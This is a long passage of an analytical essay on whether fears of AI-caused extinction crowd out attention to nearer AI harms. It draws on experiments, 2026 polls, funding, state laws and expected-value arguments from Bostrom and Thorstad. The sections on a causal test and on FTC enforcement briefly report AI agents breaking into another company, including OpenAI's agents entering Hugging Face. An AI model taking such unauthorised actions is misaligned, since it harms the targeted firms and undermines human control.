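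The essayist in Prospect suggests that the industry's leaders have come to believe their own myth. If so, their sincerity doesn't weaken his complaint about who controls the debate. Critics who want to show that attention has moved away from nearer risks therefore gain little by proving that these leaders are acting in bad faith.

A speaker's motives matter when people have to take their word for something. An executive who says a secret model is frighteningly powerful is also advertising it. The fast.ai article on extinction as an urgent priority proposes a test of sincerity: if industry leaders believe their present systems or the next ones might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Few have done anything like this. But an executive who believes in the danger could carry on because they expect a less careful rival to build the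 same thing. The test also gives no reason to doubt academics who have no data centres to close, or Coxon, who did leave.

Defenders of concern about superintelligence also speculate about their critics' motives. Häggström suggests that some AI ethicists dismiss extinction because they habitually distance themselves from science fiction, or because they see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, a view that a disaster that kills everybody doesn't fit. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay. Even if he is right about their motives, these ethicists could be right that their field is losing attention.

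### The argument in reverse

The forum post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* rejects the complaint in its title. It argues that the complaint itself distracts from possible extinction, and that laws already cover present harms while few regulations deal with extinction-level threats.

If the total amount of attention is fixed, an hour spent on bias is an hour not spent on superintelligence. Anyone who argues on this basis that concern about superintelligence diverts attention from nearer risks must accept that the reverse is also true. There is also reason to expect attention to shift toward nearer risks, because present harms have victims who can sue, vote and talk to reporters, while a future disaster has no victims yet.

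Actual cases are harder to find. The nearest is Newsom's veto of a bill about the largest models. He objected partly that it overlooked risks from smaller ones, so concern about other risks did count against a measure on catastrophe. However, he also said that the bill could burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation, which may have mattered more to him. The post's point about existing laws is also weak, since a law against discrimination helps only people who can discover and prove that software discriminated against them.

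In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly, who have both held senior posts at Cambridge centres that study existential risk, make a more careful version of the reply. They call it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once, but they object mainly to *Nature* using its influence to dismiss a danger that it lacked the expertise to rule out. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. The example shows how easily urgent business can override a warning, but NASA's managers were trying to keep to a launch schedule, not to protect people from some other harm.

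Price and Connelly's objection shows that the reversed argument is strongest when applied to an editor who tells readers to stop talking about superintelligence. The editor is trying to reduce the attention superintelligence gets, and may succeed whether or not the total amount of attention is fixed. A researcher who studies bias takes attention from superintelligence only if the two subjects share a scarce resource.

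Some work helps with both kinds of risk. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. The ITWeb columnist, who doubts that "superintelligence" has a clear meaning, wants independent testing, mandatory incident reports, and boards that know who can halt a launch. Someone who expects superintelligence next year could ask for the same measures. The two kinds of risk would compete for attention if an inspector had only a week to test a new model and had to choose between checking whether it discriminates against job applicants and checking whether it tries to escape.

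## What surveys, budgets and laws show about diversion

If the distraction argument is right, rising concern about superintelligence should reduce something measurable, such as public worry about biased software, newspaper coverage of wrongful arrests, grants for research on present harms, or the hours that legislators spend on those harms. Researchers have measured public worry fairly well, but they know much less about newspaper coverage, grants and legislators' time.

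### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. A control group read nothing, and the other participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another only about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

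Everyone then rated various risks from AI. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

The frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings of nearer harms mostly didn't fall, though they should have if people had a fixed amount of worry about AI.

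| What people rated about nearer harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after reading about catastrophe | P-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
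| Their likelihood within ten years | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact if they happened | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they happened | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the correction allows for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi registered. Only the rise in February is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and it goes against the critics, because reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing present harm.

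The drop of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for the critics, but it narrowly misses the threshold. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test in June with a larger sample and found a small rise instead. The p-value before correction, 0.45, implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in May is unlikely among the June participants. But the repetition wasn't exact, because each participant in June rated all the statements about nearer harms instead of just one. Going through a whole list might remind people of harms that thinking about extinction had made them forget.

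In the experiments by Redelmeier and colleagues, naming a disease made doctors take it more seriously, and any survey on this subject has the same problem. Someone who hasn't thought about biased software all month may still call it a serious problem when a researcher asks. Hoes and Gilardi measured how much people said they worried when asked, straight after reading five headlines. They didn't measure what people read or talk about unprompted, or what months of such headlines would do. Their experiments also covered only AI's harms in detail. They did ask about the importance of other societal issues, which would bear on Winfield's complaint about climate change, but the article gives no result for that question.

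Hoes concludes only, in the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present ones. Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the paper and admitted that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He noted that the paper tested for distraction in individual opinions but not among the advocacy groups that influence policy, though he thought events had provided evidence against that kind of distraction too.

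In the June experiment, participants considered existential risks much less likely than nearer ones but gave the two about the same impact. This is strange, because the end of humanity would be worse than biased software. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a more sensible result from a survey of 120 AI experts and 400 American voters about 18 risks. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely than economic and ethical ones, but substantially more damaging. Voters seem able to keep both judgments in mind, which makes it less surprising that a few headlines about one danger don't erase their concern about the other.

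### The pool of worry and the pool of attention

The Covid pandemic was a much stronger test of whether people have a finite pool of worry, because it frightened almost everybody for months. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents about climate change in April 2019 and June 2020. Their 2021 paper, *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, found little evidence that concern about the climate had diminished. The respondents even rated climate change as a bigger threat than Covid.

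Matthew Sisco and colleagues studied worry and attention separately in a 2023 paper, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*. People who worried more about Covid worried no less about climate change, and if anything worried more. But Twitter users gave less attention to climate change when they gave more to Covid.

This result helps critics of AI doom most, because Winfield, Mitchell and the others complain mainly about lost attention. It also shows why Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't settle the matter. But a pandemic that closes schools and offices takes up far more of people's time than superintelligence ever has, so AI warnings should divert less attention.

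### What moves people to act

Someone can believe that AI may kill everyone and do nothing about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June. Twenty-seven percent said that extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent of all voters polled named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely chose two other issues. So up to that point, fear of extinction could hardly have been crowding other issues out of voters' priorities.

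*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, chose the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children were close behind and the most consistent. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

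The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations and take existential risk seriously themselves. They think it did poorly because people are reluctant to think about death, struggle to grasp exponential growth, and have no personal experience to compare it with. They advise campaigning on jobs and children instead, in the hope that the resulting demand for regulation will also reduce the catastrophic risks. If campaigners who fear extinction follow this advice, they will be paying for publicity about nearer risks.

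The test forces people to rank the messages, so the theme in last place may still move many of them. Respondents also only said what would make them act, and the focus groups suggest that concern doesn't always lead to action. People cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw AI as a reason for political action, often thinking it was up to them to retrain. The test doesn't show whether hearing about extinction makes anyone less responsive to a message about children, but it does count against the idea that extinction is so gripping that no other subject can compete.

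### Searches, news and money

Erich Grunewald made the first serious attempt to examine diversion using evidence other than opinion in 2023, after the two open letters. He compared how searches, social media followings, fundraising and policy had changed as existential risk became prominent. Interest in AI ethics and its best-known advocates had not fallen, organisations working on present harms did not seem to be losing money, and new policies such as Biden's executive order covered those harms at length. Grunewald concluded that existential risk was unlikely to be distracting from present harms.

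His evidence covers less than a year, during which ChatGPT was drawing people to every subject connected with AI. AI ethics might have grown even faster without the warnings.

Later search data don't suggest that extinction came to dominate public interest in AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that American searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" also stayed near zero through all three events. They rose in late August 2025, when reports appeared about teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

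News coverage is harder to judge. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins as evidence that alarmist stories about AI often follow existential themes. This shows that newspapers print such stories, but not that they print fewer stories about other risks as a result. Showing that would require a count of what the same newspapers stopped printing. TechRadar's September 2026 column *Forget AI ending humanity* claims that talk of extinction has "monopolized public discourse" so thoroughly that people may be ignoring the risk to their jobs. It doesn't count articles either, and most of it reports survey results showing that people worry about their jobs more than they used to.

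Budgets so far show little evidence of diversion. In November 2023, at the height of the first wave of extinction warnings, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. In October 2025 Humanity AI, a coalition that included several of the same foundations, pledged $500 million over five years for projects on subjects such as democracy, education and work. Open Philanthropy, long the largest charitable funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on that work during this period.

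These figures are pledges, and the categories are loose, since a grant on AI and security could serve either purpose. But funding for nearer risks continued, and the two sets of funders are mostly different institutions with different histories. Ford, for example, was never likely to spend its civil rights budget on superintelligence. Diversion is more likely among donors deciding between AI safety and malaria nets, but these totals don't include them.

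The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that AI safety work made up about 2 percent of research articles on AI between 2017 and 2022. A field that small can't have taken much from AI research as a whole, but it could have taken a noticeable share of the people who would otherwise have studied bias, because that field is small too. Counting papers won't show whether that happened, but following individual researchers' careers might.

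### The autumn of 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Nothing comparable had happened since the letters of 2023, so if warnings about extinction crowd out attention to nearer risks, the effect should have been easier to see that autumn than at almost any other time.

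Extinction very likely got much more attention. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

How much the fear itself grew is less clear, because pollsters asked different questions. In March, YouGov found that 41 percent of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. At the end of September, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. Part of that gap must come from the wording, since people agree much more easily that something could threaten us than that it will destroy us. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The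 Blaze, 2026) reports another poll, from 13 to 15 September, in which 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one.

YouGov repeated one question, but over three years rather than three weeks. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42 percent of liberals in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Two data points can't show how much of the rise among liberals came after the resignation.

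Polls from that autumn consistently show that extinction had not displaced nearer risks at the top of people's lists. An ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll in October asked which dangers from the growth of AI were a "high risk". The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives these results:

| Possible consequence of AI | Share calling it a high risk |
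|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide things without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents harming humanity on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reporting a survey from the week after the resignation, also found more people worried about misuse than about AI acting alone, and wide concern about jobs. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans told the Associated Press and NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota quoted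 in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), said his first fear was losing his job, then brought up *The Terminator*.

Such rankings fit Hoes and Gilardi's results, but they can't show whether concern about any risk fell. Concern about job losses, for example, might have dropped from 70 percent in August to 65. Measuring a change requires questions asked in the same words before and after 8 September, and there are few of them. Those available show that general opinion of AI barely changed while warnings about extinction were at their loudest. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, which is within sampling error for a poll of 1,277 people. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their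 daily lives, little changed since March.

Worry about jobs was already rising before the resignation. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73 percent a year earlier. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of American workers very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21 percent in April 2025 to 30 percent in March 2026. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) described growing concern among the young, again partly about work. Fear for jobs and fear of extinction grew in the same years, which is consistent with one kind of concern about AI tending to feed another, but also with better AI causing both.

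The most relevant evidence on Winfield's own complaint comes from an annual survey by Chapman University. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that Americans now fear what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they fear climate change or cyberterrorism. A fear can fall in the ranking without anyone feeling it less, if another rises past it, so this result doesn't confirm Winfield's prediction, though it seems to fit it. The AI fears that overtook climate change were also about politics and the economy, which are nearer risks, so even if climate change did lose attention, concern about superintelligence can't be the only cause.

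LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four people in Britain said the warnings had led them to cut down on AI or stop using it, and that 69 percent wanted more regulation of AI. People who use chatbots less because they fear AI might one day kill everyone are also less exposed to the bad advice chatbots give now.

### Laws and regulators

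The clearest legislative result of the new fear is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, it would ban the development of superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until there are federal safety rules, and create a new cabinet-level agency. Sanders presents the ban together with a moratorium on new data centres and an attack on the greed of "Big Tech oligarchs". In his politics at least, existential risk has not displaced older complaints about electricity and corporate power. Some on the left still think superintelligence is the wrong target. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied to the latest warnings by denying that superintelligence is coming and saying that the danger is "the technofascists".

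The bill hasn't passed, and so far it has had little chance to displace anything. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, according to The Straits Times, so it could not have passed a law on deepfakes during the weeks when extinction dominated the news. The autumn is therefore a poor test of whether attention to extinction crowds out work on nearer risks in Congress.

State legislatures have a longer record, and several have acted on both kinds of risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* in The Paypers. Illinois passed a comparable law in July 2026, which is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm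 Morrison Foerster. All three laws address catastrophic risk, and critics would expect such laws to leave legislatures with little interest in AI's other risks.

In autumn 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks from AI, and a law protecting children and others from harmful companion chatbots within about two weeks. An Illinois law against discriminatory use of AI in employment has been in force since January 2026. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. These laws don't prove that concern about catastrophe took nothing away from nearer risks, but if it did take up legislators' time, it left enough to pass several substantial laws on present harms. All of these laws predate Coxon's resignation, so they can't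 show its effect.

Enforcement continued that autumn. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission was using an ordinary consumer protection power to examine the sort of incident that also concerns people worried about losing control of AI. An official reading about an AI agent that broke into another company would be working on both kinds of risk at once. Nobody outside the commission can see whether those officials were moved from a different kind of case, such as one about fraudulent loans.

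### What a causal test would take

Too much was also happening in the autumn of 2026 for a simple comparison of before and after. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face over the summer, the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections, and the models were improving quickly. If coverage of wrongful arrests had halved or doubled in October, any of these could have been the reason.

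A sound test of diversion needs a change in attention to superintelligence that is unrelated to how serious the nearer risks are. Hoes and Gilardi created such a change by assigning headlines at random, so their result on individual worry is more trustworthy than any of the polls. For institutions, the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, September 2026) still describes the question of distraction as contested, and lists funding, agenda-setting and regulatory attention among the parts that remain open.

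Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg ran this kind of test on American disaster relief in a 2007 paper that covered about 5,000 natural disasters around the world. Disasters that struck during the Olympic Games, when television news had less room for them, got less coverage, and the American government was less likely to send aid. The Olympics don't affect how severe a disaster is, so the lost coverage must have been the cause. One subject can therefore crowd out another in newsrooms and governments, and people can die as a result. This finding is evidence against dismissing the distraction argument as absurd on principle.

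A version for AI could use reports about nearer harms whose publication dates were set long in advance, such as annual audits of facial recognition. It would compare those that happened to come out in the same week as a sensational warning about extinction with those that came out in a quiet week. If the first group got less coverage and fewer official responses, that would support the critics. The study would also have to check whether journalists covered those reports later, because a week's delay does much less harm than a permanent loss of coverage. It should count stories about floods and epidemics as well, or it would miss the diversion that Winfield had in mind.

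An experiment could also test for diversion. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White recruited 48 American news outlets, most of them small, and had groups of them publish articles on agreed subjects on randomly chosen dates. In their 2017 paper in *Science*, they estimate that each round produced about 13,000 extra Twitter posts on the subject over a week. Repeating the experiment with articles about superintelligence would show whether posts about surveillance and deepfakes fell or rose in those weeks.

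Grants and laws change more slowly than survey answers, and researchers can't assign them at random. The closest substitute for a randomised experiment would be to compare foundations that had similar records of spending on AI before some of them opened a programme on catastrophic risk, and see whether their grants for nearer risks diverged afterwards. A similar comparison of state legislatures would be possible after their 2027 sessions, if somebody records hearings and staff hours as well as the laws that pass.

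## How to weigh an uncertain catastrophe against likelier harms

Fear of superintelligence may take little worry away from nearer risks, as Hoes and Gilardi found, but a foundation with one grant left still has to choose between them. That choice depends on how severe each harm would be as well as how likely it is. People insure their houses against fire but don't insure their umbrellas, although they are far more likely to lose an umbrella. So Winfield's view that nearer risks deserve more attention doesn't follow just from the fact that climate change is already happening and superintelligence may never exist. The usual way to combine severity with likelihood is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

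### One grant and two programmes

Suppose the foundation can afford one of two programmes that cost the same. Programme A works on a catastrophe that has a probability p of killing all 8 billion people now alive. It reduces p by one hundredth, for example from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. Programme B has a 90 percent chance of preventing 50,000 deaths from a nearer risk and otherwise achieves nothing. For now, only people alive today count.

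On average, B saves 0.9 × 50,000 = 45,000 lives, and A saves 0.01 × p × 8 billion = 80 million × p. They save the same number when p is 45,000 / 80 million, or about 0.056 percent.

| Probability of the catastrophe (p) | Lives A saves on average | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000,000 | 178 times as many |
| 1% | 800,000 | 18 times as many |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 1.8 times as many |
| 0.056% | 45,000 | the same |
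| 0.01% | 8,000 | less than a fifth |
| 0.0001% | 80 | about one 560th |

Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that the catastrophe won't happen should therefore still choose A, if A works as described. Winfield called the risk from superintelligence improbable without giving a number, and "improbable" could describe both the rows where A is much the better choice and the rows where it is much the worse one. Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5 percent is far above the dividing line.

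These averages don't show how much the programmes differ in their chances of success. When p is 1 percent, A has only one chance in 10,000 of making any difference, while B will very probably save 50,000 people. A cautious donor could choose either one. A donor who most wants to be sure of doing some good will prefer B, but one who most wants to avoid the worst outcome for the world will prefer A, perhaps even when p is below 0.056 percent.

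### How much A really achieves

The assumption that A cuts the risk by one hundredth matters as much as p, but people argue about it much less. If A cuts the risk by only a thousandth, p must exceed 0.56 percent for A to be the better choice. At a ten-thousandth, p must exceed 5.6 percent. At a millionth, A is the worse choice even if extinction is otherwise certain.

Real cost estimates suggest how demanding one hundredth is. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, saving B's 45,000 lives would cost $225 million. The paper also discusses a model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which assumes that $250 billion would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent. If the effect were proportional to the money,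 $225 million would cut the risk by about one part in 110,000, and A would be the better choice only if p were above 62 percent. That threshold can't be applied to superintelligence, because the first $225 million would probably do more than its share and AI may be cheaper to make safe than biology. But with figures like these, someone could be convinced that a catastrophe is quite likely and still choose B.

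A might also do harm, since research meant to make AI safe can make it more capable. If A has a 60 percent chance of cutting the risk by one hundredth and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, the average cut is one part in 500, and p has to exceed 0.28 percent. If the odds are even, the average cut is zero, so A is worth nothing however high p is.

The better programme doesn't have to get all the money. When p is 0.3 percent, a first grant to A that cuts the risk by one hundredth saves 240,000 lives on average. If the best researchers then have all the money they can use, a second grant to A may cut the risk by only one thousandth and save 24,000. In that case, the second grant should go to B.

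### Counting people who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Counting only people alive today, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. But Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first could rebuild a civilisation that might last another billion years.

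Bostrom quantified this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth can support a population of one billion for another billion years, there could be 10^16 more lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10^−8) would then save 10^−8 × 10^16 = 100 million lives on average. Bostrom considers the 10^16 figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them raises his estimate to 10^52 lives.

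He derives from this a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He recommends it only for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and says it has exceptions. He called minimising existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for people who judge outcomes simply by adding up welfare, in an earlier essay that Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes.

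Bostrom assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person already exists. Many people reject this, because nobody suffers a loss by never being born. They would go back to counting 8 billion deaths, and A is still a good choice if p is high enough.

### When high risk makes the future worth less

Thorstad accepts Bostrom's moral assumptions for the sake of argument and objects to the arithmetic. In *High risk, low reward*, he supposes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The expected value of the future is then

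v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries of human life if r is 20 percent, and almost a thousand centuries if r is 0.1 percent.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The probability of surviving the century rises by f × r, and survival is worth v/r, the value of this century plus all those that may follow. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Eliminating this century's risk is worth v, the value of one extra century. Halving it from 20 to 10 percent does as much good as halving it from 2 to 1 percent, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also lowers the value of survival in proportion.

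People who give alarming estimates of existential risk therefore have the most trouble showing that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad tries several changes to the model that might help their case. If the risk stays at 20 percent per century, letting civilisation become more valuable over time helps only modestly. Cutting that risk by a tenth in every future century also helps only modestly, adding five-ninths of one century's value.

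Only one of his changes makes a large difference. It assumes that humanity is in a "time of perils", when risk is high now but will soon become very low. With a 20 percent risk in each of the next two centuries and 0.01 percent after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. With fifty dangerous centuries instead of two, it is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares the two cases to having a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend or on each day of this year, with a long and happy life afterwards if you survive. It makes sense to spend a lot on surviving the weekend, but someone facing the year is almost certain to die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

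Thorstad's *Three mistakes*, later published in a journal as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), criticises particular calculations. Bostrom's figure of 10^−8 is the chance that humanity survives a full billion years. Even that small chance requires keeping the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century, while many longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent.

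Another mistake is to consider one danger in isolation, since someone saved from an engineered virus may still die in a nuclear war. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's most favourable estimates put the cost of biosecurity at $0.125 to $5 per year of life saved. This rises to $50–$200 once Thorstad includes a 20 percent total risk in every century, and to $250–$1,000 if the programme lowers the risk only in this century. He puts the same cost at about $100 for the best global health charities.

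His last objection is that people already have fewer children than they could feed, and women in most rich countries have too few to keep the population steady. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if this continues, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of Bostrom's number.

We can see how much these objections matter for the foundation's choice by changing the number of lives A protects, while still assuming that A cuts the risk by one hundredth.

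| What extinction would cost | Lives | A beats B if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive now | 8 billion | 1 in 1,800 |
| Everyone alive now and 30 billion later births | 38 billion | 1 in 8,400 |
| A future with 20% risk per century and 10 billion lives in each | 50 billion | 1 in 11,000 |
| The same future with 1% risk per century | 1 trillion | 1 in 220,000 |
| Bostrom's billion years on Earth | 10^16 | 1 in 2.2 billion |

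Thorstad's corrections remove almost all of the advantage that Bostrom gave to A, but A still does better than it did when only the living counted. Someone who accepts all the corrections could still choose A if p is 1 percent. The corrections are a good reply to the claim that the tiniest cut in extinction risk beats any ordinary good, but they don't show that nearer risks should come first.

### Would superintelligence end the time of perils?

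In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage all the other risks. This is a large omission for the debate about superintelligence, because many people who fear superintelligence expect such a turning point.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the danger of nuclear war adds up over time because a war could happen in any year, while superintelligence may be a danger that humanity faces only once, if it arrives at all. The post also objects to using a single fixed level of risk. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng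 thinks this annual risk was at least ten times too high. At 0.01 percent per year, the chance of lasting that long is 37 percent. Someone who finds the two annual risks equally credible should put the chance of survival at about 18 percent, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the lower risk is right.

By the same reasoning, showing that a time of perils is unlikely isn't enough to make Thorstad's case. A 1 percent chance that cutting the risk is worth 160 centuries adds 1.6 centuries to its expected value, sixteen times what the same cut is worth in his simple model. But it's unclear why the chance should be 1 percent. The post gives a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure wasn't 0.5 or 50 percent, the author called it a subjective judgement.

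Thorstad calls this kind of move the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on his blog Reflective Altruism. People assign a modest probability to a claim without giving significant new evidence, then rely on the size of the stakes to make it important. He points out that anyone can play this "naming game", because there is almost always another unlikely claim with enormous stakes to name. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's complaint about the detective who suggests Mortimer Snodgrass as a suspect. A defender of the time of perils hypothesis can reply that a negligible probability also needs a reason. Neither side can simply pick a starting probability and demand that the other disprove it.

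### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky gave the most extreme version of the problem its name in *Pascal's Mugging*. A few symbols can describe an unimaginably large number, so a person can enlarge a promise or threat much faster than it becomes less believable.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the puzzle into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger says he has magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. On average, Pascal would gain 100 happy days and lose one. He can find no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over the wallet.

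Pascal's mistake may be that he names his probability before hearing the offer and then doesn't change it. Earlier in the dialogue he is more careful, and thinks the mugger is much less likely to pay him 20,000 livres than 100. A commenter on the forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests another answer. There might be a being somewhere who will reward Pascal even more for keeping his wallet. He has no better evidence for the mugger's story than for that one, and takes the mugger seriously only because the mugger is talking to him.

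The computer scientist Nick Szabo thinks real movements exploit the same weakness. The blog post *Probability* (2013) reprints his warning against "Pascal's scams", which are appeals to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with very large consequences. According to the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, he confirmed that he had believers in the singularity in mind. His main argument is that when the evidence is poor, nobody can tell a one-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-a-billion chance. In the foundation's case, A saves 80,000 lives on average at the first probability and less than a tenth of a life at the second.

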